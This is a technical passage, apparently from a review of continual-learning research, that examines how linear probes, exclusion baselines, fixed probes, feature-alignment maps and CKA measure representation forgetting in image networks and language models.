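Reblitz-Richardson also studied OLMo-2 1B at 37 pre-training checkpoints. A linear probe that separated morally loaded sentences from neutral ones reached about 95% by step 4,000 and stayed there until step 36,000, so its score did not reflect any change in the features during that period.

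The proposed remedy, fragility, adds random noise to the features and records how much it takes to bring the probe below 60%. The geometry is simple for a linear probe with two classes. If an input lies at distance $d$ on the correct side of the boundary, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in every feature, the probe still gets it right with probability

$$\Phi(d/\sigma),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This falls to 60% when $\sigma$ is about $4d$. An encoder that puts every input three times as far from the boundary tolerates three times as much noise, although both encoders may give 100% accuracy without noise.

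Doubling all the features doubles $d$ without changing any prediction. This confound was serious in Reblitz-Richardson's experiments, where the average noise needed fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, which looked like growing fragility. After rescaling each layer by the typical size of its features, Reblitz-Richardson found that the measure was nearly flat, going from 13.8 to 15.0. Comparisons between checkpoints in continual learning need the same correction, especially because, in Lanzillotta and colleagues' theory, old class means shrink during later training.

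A smaller result held up better after the correction. Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned an early checkpoint on moral tales, on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", or on text by Darwin. Peak probe accuracy was 74%, 75% and 75%, respectively. The model trained on the repeated statements was the most fragile both before and after the correction, with a corrected tolerance of 1.37 against 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. However, the correction removed about two thirds of the difference, and the 95% interval for the comparison with the moral tales, 0.01 to 0.91, barely excludes zero.

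Saturation weakens Zheng and colleagues' conclusion that most continual learning methods add no knowledge to the encoder, which is based partly on nearly identical probe scores on CLINC150. If 91% is about the most that a linear probe can get from 100 examples per class, the encoders could differ a good deal and still score the same. FewRel is the better test because its scores had room to rise.

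In OLMo-2 1B, the scores of the probes for context-dependent morality and grammatical word order both levelled off near 77%. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether this limit comes from the model or from using a linear probe on averaged features.

### Information that a linear probe misses

A linear probe can also overstate forgetting. Suppose inputs of class 1 have features $(0,0)$ or $(1,1)$, and inputs of class 2 have $(0,1)$ or $(1,0)$, with all four equally common. The features determine the class exactly, but no straight line classifies more than three of the four points correctly. If later training rearranged an old task's features in this way, probe accuracy would fall from 100% to 75% with no loss of information.

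It is less clear how often this happens in language models. Hewitt and Liang found some evidence of it when they probed ELMo for the word on which each word in a sentence grammatically depends. Even after they tuned the probes for selectivity, one with two hidden layers scored 92.8%, against 91.0% for the counterpart of a linear probe. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) compared linear probes with probes that have a hidden layer on newer models, testing for a word's dictionary form and its inflection. The hidden layer seldom improved selectivity and often reduced it in English, Chinese, German, French and Russian, but it helped for several families of models in Turkish. A linear probe therefore seems a reasonable default, though it can fail on particular data.

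The old information may also be in another layer or at another token. In Davari and colleagues' image network, probe accuracy fell only in the upper layers. For sentence tasks, Zheng and colleagues read BERT's features at a special first token and Pythia's at the last word, so their probes do not detect information held elsewhere in the sentence.

Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, show how much a probe's result depends on the position it reads. They fine-tuned BERT and the related models RoBERTa and ALBERT, and probed each layer before and after fine-tuning. One probe had to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, reading either the first token or the average over all tokens. The table gives the change in this probe's accuracy, in points, averaged over the upper six layers.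 CoLA tests whether a model can judge grammar, and SST-2 whether it can judge if film reviews are positive.

| Model | CoLA, first token | CoLA, average | SST-2, first token | SST-2, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.73 | +1.45 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa | +5.35 | +1.74 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| ALBERT | +3.39 | +0.66 | −5.15 | −2.73 |

Training on grammar appears to teach the models about word order when the probe reads only the first token, but most of the gain disappears when it reads an average of the tokens. The fine-tuned models then rarely beat the original ones probed the same way. Attention is the mechanism by which each token draws on the others, and Mosbach and colleagues found that RoBERTa's first token spread its attention more widely in the last three layers after fine-tuning. At least part of the gain therefore probably came from the first token gathering information that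 the other tokens already held.

The losses after SST-2 are harder to interpret because they appear at both positions, so a move away from the first token cannot explain all of them. Mosbach and colleagues also attached the original word-prediction layer to the fine-tuned encoders of BERT and RoBERTa, and its predictions got worse, more so after SST-2 than after CoLA. But that layer was fitted to the old features, so, like any old classifier on a changed encoder, it could fail just because it no longer matches the new ones. Mosbach and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may have removed the knowledge of word order or may only have made it no longer linearly separable, and that their probes cannot tell which. A probe with a small hidden layer could help if it were also trained on random labels as a control. If it recovered the lost points and its control score did not rise, the information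 would still be there. If it did not recover them, the information might still be there, since another probe might succeed.

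## Knowledge retained, present beforehand or learned again

Even a carefully fitted probe can mislead about what a model has kept, because a high score on an old task is evidence of retention only if the probe would score much lower had the model never trained on that task. If a linear probe still scores 87% on an old task after the model has trained on many later ones, the encoder has features that separate the old task's classes. A common conclusion is that the encoder has therefore kept most of what it learned from the task, but this doesn't follow from the score alone.

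That premise can fail because the encoder already had the features, from pre-training or earlier tasks, or because later tasks teach the same features, so the encoder would have them by the end anyway. The table gives invented probe scores for three encoders.

| Encoder | Before the task | Just after it | At the end | At the end, had it skipped the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retained the features | 50 | 90 | 87 | 52 |
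| Had them beforehand | 85 | 90 | 87 | 87 |
| Learned them again | 50 | 90 | 87 | 87 |

Representation forgetting is 3 points in every row because it depends only on the two middle columns of scores. But only the first encoder's final score is due to the task.

### Relative forgetting

Hess and colleagues bring in the score from before the task. They define relative forgetting, the share of the accuracy gained by training on a task that is lost afterwards, as

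$$\text{relative forgetting} = \frac{S(j,j) - S(j+n,\,j)}{S(j,j) - S(j-1,\,j)},$$

where $S(i,j)$ is the score on task $j$ just after training on task $i$, and $n$ is the number of tasks since task $j$. The score can be either observed accuracy or probe accuracy. A result of 0 means no loss, and 1 means that the whole gain has gone. The result is negative if later tasks raise the score further, and above 1 if the score falls below its starting point.

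Suppose probe accuracy on a task is 85% before training on it, 91% just after and 86% at the end, while the accuracy of the model's own classifier goes from 0% to 95% and then to 10%. The probe loses 5 points and the classifier loses 85, but as a share of what each gained from training, the losses are similar, at 83% (5/6) for the probe and 89% (85/95) for the classifier.

The two scores start so far apart because the probe gets labelled examples of the task and the model's own classifier has had none. Hess and colleagues compare the classifier's position to being asked which pictures belong to an unknown category, which anyone could only guess. They compare the probe's position to being shown a picture and asked which others belong to the same category, where being good at spotting visual similarities helps.

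Relative forgetting is unreliable when the gain is small. If the probe in the example had ended at 87% or 85%, its relative forgetting would have been 67% or 100%. A one-point change in the final observed accuracy would have moved the other figure by only about one percentage point. Relative forgetting also can't detect features that the encoder learned again. It is 7.5%, 60% and 7.5% for the three encoders in the table, so it identifies the one that had the features beforehand but doesn't distinguish between the other two.

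### Leaving a task out

Hess and colleagues tested these ideas on MiniImageNet, a set of small photographs in 100 classes with 500 training images each. They divided the classes into 20 tasks of five, fine-tuned a randomly initialized ResNet-18 on 19 of them in sequence, and kept the twentieth unseen. In every test, the model chose among the five classes of one task, so guessing would give 20% accuracy. They repeated the experiment with five random divisions of the classes.

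Training on the earlier tasks had already raised the network's probe accuracy on the sixth task's classes, so there was less left to gain from training on the sixth task itself. After a few more tasks, both probe accuracy and observed accuracy had lost nearly all of that gain. For the first few tasks, observed accuracy also lost its whole gain, but the probe's relative forgetting levelled off well below 1 after one or two new tasks.

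To find out what had survived from those early tasks, Hess and colleagues trained an exclusion baseline, a second network that goes through the same sequence but skips task $j$. Its disadvantage is

$$\mathrm{EXC}(i,j) = A^{*}(i,j) - A^{*}_{-j}(i,j),$$

where $A^{*}_{-j}$ is the probe accuracy of the network that skipped the task. Both probes train on the full labelled data of task $j$, so most of what the probe itself learns cancels out in the subtraction. The table gives the difference in percentage points, with the standard error of the final figure.

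| Task left out | Just after the task | After all 19 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.4 | 0.1 ± 0.4 |
| 2 | 15.9 | 0.2 ± 1.1 |
| 3 | 15.1 | 0.8 ± 0.4 |
| 4 | 16.5 | 1.8 ± 1.3 |
| 5 | 11.9 | 2.3 ± 1.2 |
| 6 | 13.2 | 1.0 ± 1.0 |
| 7 | 14.0 | 1.2 ± 1.5 |
| 8 | 13.0 | 0.5 ± 0.7 |
| 9 | 15.3 | 1.2 ± 1.2 |

Training on the first task gave the network a 23.4-point advantage on that task, but almost none of it remained at the end. The part of the task's probe score that persisted came from features the network also learns from the other 18 tasks.

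The average advantage shrank from 15.4 points to 1.0. Hess and colleagues say the errors are too large to tell whether a small difference remains. All nine final figures are positive, which hints at a faint trace of each task, but the figures aren't independent because the same five networks are on one side of every comparison.

An exclusion baseline can't show whether the network kept the shared features throughout or lost and relearned them. Hess and colleagues write at one point that the network can learn the common information again from later tasks, and at another that it doesn't forget this information because every task repeats it. Probing the encoder many times during the next task could help distinguish the two, since a drop in probe accuracy followed by a recovery would point to relearning.

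The main results also held on CIFAR-100, though with smaller effects, and when Hess and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a vote among the 20 nearest training images. They saw similar trends with Barlow Twins, a training method that uses no labels. With this method, the network learned little that was specific to each task, and probe accuracy on the first tasks could end up higher than just after training on them. Hess and colleagues attribute this to features being more alike from task to task, rather than to resistance to forgetting. They think the same features keep recurring during training.

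Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025), in *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, repeated the before-and-after measurement with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Probe accuracy on the fifth task rose during training on it and then quickly returned to its earlier level. The study did not repeat the exclusion baseline.

Kozal and colleagues also tested the probe on unusual training images, which a network tends to classify correctly only if it has trained on them. They identified these images by training 250 networks on random halves of the data. Probes on encoders trained only on other tasks still classified a substantial portion of them correctly. They conclude that an image that needs to be memorised in ordinary training may not need to be when tasks are learned in sequence. The probe may instead have memorised the images, since it was fitted to the training set of the task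 they came from.

### What forgetting costs on a new task

If only task-specific features disappear, the loss might matter only to people who want to return to the old tasks. Hess and colleagues quote an earlier paper on image networks, in which Zhang, Dou and Wu concluded that "representation learning and catastrophic forgetting are largely separate issues".

They tested this with the unseen twentieth task and an ensemble that cannot forget because it keeps a copy of the encoder from the end of every task. At test time, the ensemble joins the features from all the copies into one vector and fits a single linear probe to it. Each copy has learned exactly what the ordinary network had learned by that point, so any advantage comes from features that the ordinary network later lost.

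After the first task, the ensemble and the ordinary network are identical. From then on, probe accuracy on the unseen task improved by 27.4% for the ensemble and 9.3% for the ordinary network. These appear to be relative improvements. Measured from an untrained network, the total gains were 36.5 and 24.9 points, so the final scores differ by 11.6 points, whereas percentage-point improvements of 27.4 and 9.3 would have put them about 18 points apart. All four figures are consistent if probe accuracy was about 64% after the first task, which would make the later gains about 18 and 6 points.

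The same arithmetic implies that a probe on the untrained network scored about 45%, more than twice the guessing rate. The comparison also depends heavily on the starting point. Measured from the untrained network, sequential fine-tuning achieved about two thirds of the ensemble's gain, because the first task contributed a large part of both gains.

With 19 copies, the ensemble's probe has 19 times as many features, which alone could raise its score. Hess and colleagues therefore compressed these features to the size of a single encoder's output. The score dropped slightly but stayed well above the ordinary network's.

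The table gives results for the ensemble and several training methods. The middle column is the average probe accuracy on each task just after training on it.

| Method | Just after each task | Gain on the unseen task |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Ensemble | 86.4 | 36.5 |
| Replay, 20 images per class | 81.5 | 24.7 |
| Replay, 100 images per class | 82.1 | 30.9 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 85.2 | 32.1 |
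| PackNet | 79.2 | 19.5 |

PackNet gives each task its own set of weights, so it forgets nothing, yet it gained the least on the unseen task. Hess and colleagues think its features are too specialized to one task to help much with others. Replay with 20 images per class had lower relative forgetting than plain fine-tuning but no larger gain, partly because the network had learned less from each task. Even with 100 images per class, a fifth of the data, comparison with the exclusion baseline showed little task-specific knowledge at the end. The same comparison did show some with Learning without Forgetting.

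An encoder can do better than the ensemble. Hess and colleagues (2026) split datasets at random into four parts with the same mix of classes, so that the kind of data never changed. The ensemble still did consistently worse than a network trained on all the data so far. The gap between the ensemble and ordinary fine-tuning therefore measures how much forgetting lowers performance, but closing it would not make training in sequence as good as training on everything at once.

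### High scores that training on the task cannot explain

An exclusion baseline also appears, under another name, in research on machine unlearning, which tries to make a trained model lose what it learned from particular data. *Erased, but Not Gone* compares unlearning methods against a ResNet-18 trained on nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. This network never assigns an image to the missing class, so its observed accuracy on that class is 0%, but a linear probe still classifies 45.1% of the class's images correctly.

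That figure changes how one should read the others. A method called SCRUB brought observed accuracy on the unwanted class down from 98.7% to 0%, while probe accuracy fell from 98.2% to 46.0%. Without the baseline, 46.0% looks like a good deal of leftover knowledge, but it is less than a point above the network that never trained on the class. A method called POUR-P also reached 0% observed accuracy, and its probe accuracy was 83.4%, which is 38 points above the baseline. (SCRUB's features still differ from the baseline's by other measures in the same study.)

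The networks started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, so some of the useful features behind the 45.1% probably came from there rather than from the other nine classes.

*Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* shows why probe accuracy needs a baseline. It reports results for a ResNet-18 trained on ten tasks from CIFAR-100. The network's accuracy on the first task was 54.8% just after training on it and 0% at the end. Linear probes on the two lowest blocks of the final network scored 66.9% and 66.2%.

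The probes therefore did better on the task than the network ever had. (Another table in the paper gives 63.0% for the network's accuracy just after the first task, which is also lower than the probes' accuracy.) The paper suggests that later tasks refined the early features. If so, the network learned that refinement from the later tasks, so it can't count as knowledge retained from the first one. Low-level features such as edges and textures help with almost any task, so a probe on them might score well even if the network had never been trained on the first task.

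For the top block, the paper reports that probe accuracy fell from 61.6% to 46.8% and calls this a retention of 76%. That calculation treats zero as the score of a network that knows nothing. With a baseline of $b$, the retained share is

$$\frac{46.8 - b}{61.6 - b}.$$

| Assumed score without the task | Retained share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 76% |
| 10% (guessing) | 71% |
| 30% | 53% |
| 40% | 31% |
| 45% | 11% |

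The last three baselines are invented but plausible, since an untrained network seems to have scored 45% on MiniImageNet's easier five-class test.

The paper's other evidence doesn't provide the missing baseline. The paper resets the classifier by freezing the encoder and training a new linear layer on the old task, which is the same as training a linear probe. It also reports that saved copies of the network still have their original accuracy, but any saved copy would, so this doesn't show what the final network has kept.

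### Language models before the first task

Zheng and colleagues fitted probes to several language models both before and after fine-tuning the models on the tasks in sequence. They averaged the scores over all tasks, using accuracy for CLINC150 and FewRel and F1 for the two named-entity recognition datasets.

| Model | Data | Before | After | Before as a share of after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410m | CLINC150 | 91.1 | 91.1 | 100% |
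| GPT-2 base | CLINC150 | 83.7 | 85.3 | 98% |
| GPT-2 large | CLINC150 | 92.0 | 93.9 | 98% |
| Pythia-410m | FewRel | 52.2 | 77.4 | 67% |
| BERT-base | OntoNotes5 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 74% |
| BERT-base | I2B2 | 58.2 | 73.4 | 79% |

On CLINC150, Pythia's probe score was as high before the first task as after the last, so the large probe gap on this dataset doesn't show that the encoder retained anything from the 15 tasks. The result does show that fine-tuning preserved the features Pythia already had from pre-training, or at least the ones this probe uses. Relative forgetting is not informative here because the gain over the whole sequence is 0.03 points, many times smaller than the variation between runs.

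The gains on FewRel and the name-finding datasets are between 15 and 25 points, so the encoder learned something on these datasets and still retained it at the end. But it isn't clear which tasks it learned this from. Calculating relative forgetting requires the probe score on each task just before and just after training on that task, and these scores can't be recovered from averages over all the tasks.

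The SEQ* result on FewRel comes close to an exclusion baseline. Pythia's encoder ended with the same probe accuracy whether it trained on only the first task or on all eight, so on average, training on the other seven had no visible effect.

The comparison is inexact. Plain fine-tuning could have lowered the encoder's score on the first task by 7 points and still produced the same average if the encoder was a point ahead on each of the other seven. SEQ* also allocated future classes in advance and trained for three passes instead of five. The result doesn't show whether the encoder learned nothing specific from the seven later tasks or learned something and then forgot it. Either way, the high final probe score on FewRel is mostly due to pre-training and the first task.

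A true exclusion baseline for a language model would repeat the sequence once for each task, leaving that task out. It wouldn't have to start from the beginning every time. Up to the task in question, both models have the same history, so the second can start from a saved copy. For the 15 tasks of CLINC150, this comes to

$$14 + 13 + \dots + 1 = 105$$

extra rounds of training, compared with 15 for the sequence itself. Testing only a few of the tasks would cost much less. On CLINC150, there would be little to find with linear probe accuracy, since the score has nowhere to fall from. FewRel or a name-finding dataset would be a better choice.

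### What pre-training contributes

Pythia's developers published copies of the models from many stages of pre-training, so Zheng and colleagues could run the same test on encoders with less pre-training. They used copies from steps 0, 16, 128, 1,000, 10,000 and 143,000, where step 0 is a network with random weights and step 143,000 is the finished model. They fitted probes to each copy before and after sequential fine-tuning.

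Probe accuracy before fine-tuning fell between pre-training steps 0 and 128, then rose again from step 1,000 onwards. Zheng and colleagues describe the early phase as overfitting, in which the model memorises its training text. This explanation is doubtful, because after 128 steps a model has completed less than a thousandth of its pre-training.

For the two smallest models, probe accuracy fell again between step 10,000 and the end. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to a gap between pre-training and the tasks, which fine-tuning then closed. So a low score before the first task doesn't always mean that the encoder lacks the information. The information may be somewhere other than the last word of the text, where these probes read the features. Part of the gain on FewRel could likewise come from training that moved information to that position.

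Even the random networks reached high probe accuracy after sequential fine-tuning on CLINC150, but pre-training made a considerable difference on FewRel.

Random weights can support a good probe score because they don't destroy the input. As a simplified case, suppose an untrained network gives each word a random vector of length 1 with 1,024 entries, and represents a request as the sum of its words' vectors. The inner product of two different word vectors is then close to zero, with a typical size of

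$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1024}} \approx 0.03.$$

If a class vector equals the vector for "balance", short requests score near 1 if they contain the word and near 0 if they don't. With eight other words in the request, the typical error is about 0.09. The probe can therefore recognise requests about a bank balance by their words alone, although the network has learned nothing.

A real transformer with random weights mixes its word vectors in a more complicated way, but its output can still retain much of the information about which words occurred. Many CLINC150 requests contain words that indicate what the user wants. FewRel is harder because the same words can express different relations, depending on how they connect the two named entities, which would explain why pre-training matters more there.

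Zheng and colleagues conclude instead that the transformer's architecture helps it resist forgetting. Their results with random networks show that, on an easy dataset, a network can get a high probe score without pre-training. But a network that has usable features both at the start and at the end has not necessarily resisted forgetting. A test of the architecture would compare transformers with other networks that have the same starting score, gain from each task and amount of later training.

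### Does the sequence teach the encoder anything?

When they motivate SEQ*, Zheng and colleagues state that pre-trained models learn no new knowledge about the tasks from sequential fine-tuning. This seems at first to conflict with their experiments on pre-training, where they report that sequential fine-tuning raises probe accuracy at nearly every stage and conclude that transformers can absorb new knowledge incrementally.

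The timing of the rise resolves most of the conflict. Zheng and colleagues report that probe accuracy always increases during the first task and then, with generative models, stays level or rises further. They attribute most of the total improvement to a general adaptation from pre-training to the new kind of data. The SEQ* result on FewRel supports this. So the encoder does learn, but mainly during the first task, and most of what it learns applies to all the tasks.

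The word "incrementally" therefore has little support. The experiments with different stages of pre-training compare scores from before the first task and after the last, so they can't show whether a random network improved with every task or only with the first. The claim that encoders learn nothing new is also too strong, even if restricted to later tasks, because LAMOL leads in probe accuracy on FewRel.

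The same reading partly fits the image networks. On MiniImageNet, the ordinary network made most of its total gain on unseen classes during the first task, about 19 of 25 points by the arithmetic above. But those networks also learned knowledge specific to each task, worth between 12 and 23 points, and then lost it. The published averages for language models don't show whether those models ever made similar task-specific gains.

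### Are general features worth keeping?

One may object that this is the wrong standard. Someone who wants to fit a new classifier to an encoder needs features that work, whether they came from the old task, pre-training or more recent training. Features that serve many tasks are also the most valuable, because they make new tasks easier to learn and allow a model to recover an old one from a few stored examples. On this view, a probe score of 91% on CLINC150 is a good result regardless of where the features came from.

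The objection is right about the use of the encoder. An exclusion difference of zero means only that the model didn't need training on a task to know what it now knows, and it may still know something about that task. If a language student's later lessons repeat all the words from the first one, the student still knows those words, and it would be odd to say that they had forgotten the first lesson.

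But it makes the claim about usefulness rather than memory, and usefulness needs its own test. The natural test is probe accuracy on tasks outside the sequence, and by that measure forgetting did matter on MiniImageNet, as the ensemble showed. When a task contains something that no other task repeats, such as the names in one company's records, a good score on general features doesn't make up for losing it.

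General features can also be lost. Hess and colleagues repeated their MiniImageNet experiment with a network first trained on ImageNet, the much larger collection from which MiniImageNet was drawn. Its features suited the tasks very well at the start, but the network soon lost that advantage during sequential fine-tuning. Hess and colleagues suspect that no five-class task could teach features that good, so nothing in the sequence maintained them.

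Pythia's features showed no measurable loss after 15 tasks of CLINC150, but its training was much gentler than the image network's. Pythia's encoder mostly trained for five passes over each task with a learning rate of 0.00001, while the image network trained for 50 passes with a learning rate of 0.001. Finding out how much of the difference is due to these settings, rather than to the models or the data, would require training the same language model at several learning rates.

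## Whether the old information is still in a form the model uses

A model may be unable to do an old task even if its encoder retains information it could only have learned from that task. "BERT still knows the news topics" can mean that a new probe can decode the topics, that an old readout can still decode them, or that BERT's own computation relies on them. A probe fitted after the later training tests only the first of these.

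### Three readouts of one checkpoint

A fixed probe tests whether the information has kept its old form. The experimenter fits it just after task $j$, saves it, and applies it unchanged after a later task $i$. If $F(i,j)$ is its accuracy at that point, its loss splits into two parts:

$$A^{*}(j,j) - F(i,j) = \big[A^{*}(j,j) - A^{*}(i,j)\big] + \big[A^{*}(i,j) - F(i,j)\big].$$

The left bracket is representation forgetting. The right bracket is the accuracy that the probe loses only because the features have changed form. Refitting the probe recovers this accuracy.

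A fixed probe can distinguish classifier drift from feature drift, which the probe gap cannot. In the worked example from the section on classifier drift, the line with normal $(0.75, -1)$ separated the old input from the new one before the training step. If only the class vectors move, that line still gives 0.25 for the old input, so the fixed probe is right and the model's classifier is wrong. If the features move instead, the line gives −1.07, so the fixed probe and the model's classifier are both wrong, but a refitted probe succeeds.

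| Own classifier | Fixed probe | Refitted probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | High | The features kept their form, and the classifier moved |
| Low | Low | High | The features changed form but still separate the classes |
| Low | Low | Low | A linear classifier can no longer separate the classes at this layer |
| High | Low | High | The features and the classifier changed together, as replay allows |

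These interpretations assume that all three readouts use the same set of classes. Otherwise, the result in the top row could also come from a classifier that did not change but has more competing classes.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, applied both fixed and refitted probes to a language model. Their prompts pair names with one-word tasks, add distracting text, and then ask for the task of one name. During reinforcement learning, a fixed probe's accuracy at identifying the right answer fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while a refitted probe scored 79.2%. About 7 of the 15 points lost therefore came from reduced separability, and about 8 from a change in the information's form. The experiment tested a general skill, reading a prompt, rather than an old task, but the same subtraction would work for news topics.

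How long a fixed probe keeps working varies greatly. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied probes from four base language models to two successors of each, one fine-tuned on a stronger model's written reasoning and one tuned to follow instructions. It reports that the probes transferred even though the features had rotated. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), fixed probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps.

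The information survived in that second case. An affine map (a matrix plus a constant shift) from the new features to the old ones restored the probes' accuracy in all nine cases, even though it was fitted without labels. Rotation alone recovered about half of the lost accuracy, much like the Procrustes alignment that Anthes and colleagues tried on an image network. A fixed probe's failure is therefore poor evidence that information was lost, though a probe that still works is good evidence that the information has kept its form.

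A fixed probe needs a checkpoint from before the later training. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* doesn't need one because it uses a probe to compare kept and deleted grammar rules within a single model. It reports the best test accuracy over all layers, so that the measure can detect a form of a rule that survives in only one layer.

### Mapping the new features back onto the old

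*Lost or Hidden?* (May 2026) asks how much of the old form a linear map can restore in a ResNet-18. The tests are task-incremental, and the method has four steps:

1. After task $t$, save the encoder and fit a probe to its features $h_t(x)$.
2. Train on later tasks and compute the new features $h_{t+s}(x)$ of the same images.
3. On the old task's training images, find the map that best turns new features into old ones:

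$$\min_{W,b}\ \mathbb{E}_x\, \big\|W h_{t+s}(x) + b - h_t(x)\big\|^2.$$

4. Apply the saved probe to test images, with and without the map.

When the network learned CIFAR-10 as two tasks of five classes, plain fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of the network's own classifier on the first task from 93.3% to 66.9%. With Learning without Forgetting, it fell only from 91.4% to 90.8%. The saved probe also lost accuracy, most of all under plain fine-tuning and under EWC, a method that penalises changes to weights the old task relied on. The map restored all of the probe's lost accuracy with Learning without Forgetting, and most of it with the other methods.

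A longer sequence used ten tasks of 20 classes each from a small version of ImageNet. Under plain fine-tuning and EWC, the saved probe's accuracy on old tasks quickly dropped to slightly above zero. The map recovered much of the lost accuracy at every later stage, though under plain fine-tuning it recovered less as tasks accumulated. A three-layer nonlinear map did no better on the shorter sequences, so what a simple map can restore seems to be mostly linear.

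The labels enter this test indirectly. If training has squeezed each class of old features onto its mean, as neural collapse predicts, the map's target for an image is the mean of its class, and fitting the map is the same as fitting a linear probe by least squares. More generally, a linear map followed by a linear probe is a linear classifier on the new features, so it can't beat the best refitted probe. The test also checks details of the old features that the class labels don't capture.

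To examine those details, the study uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each feature vector as a few active units out of a longer list. Some units respond to recognisable patterns, such as penguins or brown, furry objects. The study trains the autoencoder on the old features, keeps it fixed, and counts a unit as active if it exceeds its own average on at least 5% of the training images. Many units became inactive after later training, and the map made a large fraction of them active again. With Learning without Forgetting on two tasks of the small ImageNet, almost none remained inactive after the map was applied.

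The study also fitted classifiers to predict from the new features whether a missing unit would have been active on an image. Their F1 scores varied by unit. After plain fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, the score was 0.44 for a unit that responded to birds and 0.28 for one that responded to both cats and cars.

No unit met the study's definition of "lost", but that definition requires an F1 of exactly zero. If a unit is active on 10% of images, a classifier that guesses "active" at random half the time has a precision of 0.1 and a recall of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.17. Random guessing is therefore enough to keep a unit from counting as lost, so the absence of lost units shows very little. The accuracy that the map fails to restore is better evidence that some information is gone, or at least that a linear readout can no longer access it.

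### A theory of change by linear transformation

Kim, Kim and Sohn (2025), in *Measuring Representational Shifts in Continual Learning*, turn the same idea into a theory. Their representation discrepancy is the largest distance that remains after the best linear map:

$$D = \min_{T}\ \max_{x}\ \big\|h_t(x) - T\,h_{t+s}(x)\big\|.$$

If $D$ is small, some probe must do nearly as well on the new features as a given probe did on the old ones. Let $C$ be the weight matrix of the old probe, and let $a$ be the difference between its weight vectors for the correct class and a rival class. Using a probe with weights $CT$ on the new features changes the margin between those classes by at most $\|a\|D$, so an input is still classified correctly if its old margin over every rival was larger than the corresponding bound.

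The converse does not hold, because $D$ can be large while probe accuracy is unchanged. This happens when the encoder has dropped details that no linear map can recover but that were not needed to tell the classes apart.

For a fully connected network, Kim and colleagues prove that the discrepancy at a given layer is at most

$$\mu c R\;\frac{\omega^2 + \omega}{\omega^2 + 1}.$$

Here $R$ is the length of the layer's longest feature vector just after the old task, $\mu$ and $c$ are constants of the network, and $\omega$ is how far the features one layer below have moved relative to their size. If $\omega$ grows steadily with each new task, the bound rises until $\omega$ is about 2.4 and then settles slightly lower, at $\mu c R$. (The paper puts the peak 35% above the final level, but the formula gives 21%.)

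Probes on image networks gave similar results. When the network learned CIFAR-100 as 50 two-class tasks, representation forgetting of the first task grew for about ten tasks and then stayed within a narrow range. Upper layers lost more and levelled off sooner, while wider networks took longer to level off. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* likewise found in its simplified model that depth makes forgetting worse.

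The theory assumes that a linear map can turn each layer's later weights into its earlier ones. Such a map exists whenever the weight matrices are square and invertible, so the assumption is easy to satisfy but isn't evidence that the features changed linearly. The result is an upper bound on the discrepancy, and the actual discrepancy could follow a different curve.

### Similarity to the old features

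Many studies skip the probe and measure how similar the new features are to the old ones. A common measure is linear CKA, short for centred kernel alignment:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}.$$

$X$ and $Y$ hold the old and new features of the same inputs, with one row per input and each feature's average over the inputs subtracted. The norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the new features are a rotated or uniformly rescaled copy of the old ones, and it falls towards 0 as they become unrelated.

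In *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, Davari and colleagues compared CKA with linear probes in image networks trained on two tasks from CIFAR-10. The table gives some of their results for the first task, with the lowest block numbered 0.

| Network and block | CKA with old features | Change in probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, block 1 | 0.93 | +1.3 |
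| ResNet, block 4 | 0.31 | −1.1 |
| ResNet, block 5 (last) | 0.22 | −5.7 |
| VGG, block 1 | 0.93 | −1.1 |
| VGG, block 3 | 0.66 | −6.1 |

The last ResNet block has a CKA similarity of only 0.22, but its probe lost less than 6 points. Block 3 of VGG, an older type of image network, stayed far more similar, yet its probe lost slightly more. At a CKA of 0.93, the probe improved in one network and got worse in the other. The comparison is somewhat loose because Davari and colleagues took the CKA values from an earlier study with the same set-up instead of computing them on their own networks.

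Simple arithmetic shows that the two measures can come apart completely. Take 100 uncorrelated features with equal variance. Multiplying one of them by 10 lowers CKA to

$$\frac{100 + 99}{\sqrt{100}\,\sqrt{100^2 + 99}} \approx 0.20,$$

although dividing by 10 undoes the change, so the best linear classifier is exactly as accurate as before. Deleting one feature leaves CKA at 0.995, but if that feature alone distinguished the classes, every probe falls to chance. CKA weights each direction by its variance, while a classifier may depend on a direction with hardly any.

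CKA can't replace a fixed probe either. Swapping the two features in the toy encoder from the first section leaves CKA at 1 but reduces a fixed probe's accuracy to 0%. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) found that probes don't necessarily transfer better between language models whose features are better aligned.

### Decodable information that the model ignores

Even if a fixed probe still works, the model may not use the information the probe finds. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, traces this problem to researchers training the probe after the model and on a different objective. The probe's accuracy therefore shows what information the features contain, but doesn't show whether the model's predictions depend on it.

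Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with a property that could not help the model. They trained pre-BERT sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version, they kept only the 69,652 training pairs whose main verbs were in the past tense, so knowing the tense did not help with the task.

Probes still recovered tense with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored 80% to 83% on encoders trained on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from pretrained word vectors. When the word vectors were initialized randomly, the probes scored 61% to 64%, whether or not tense varied in the training data.

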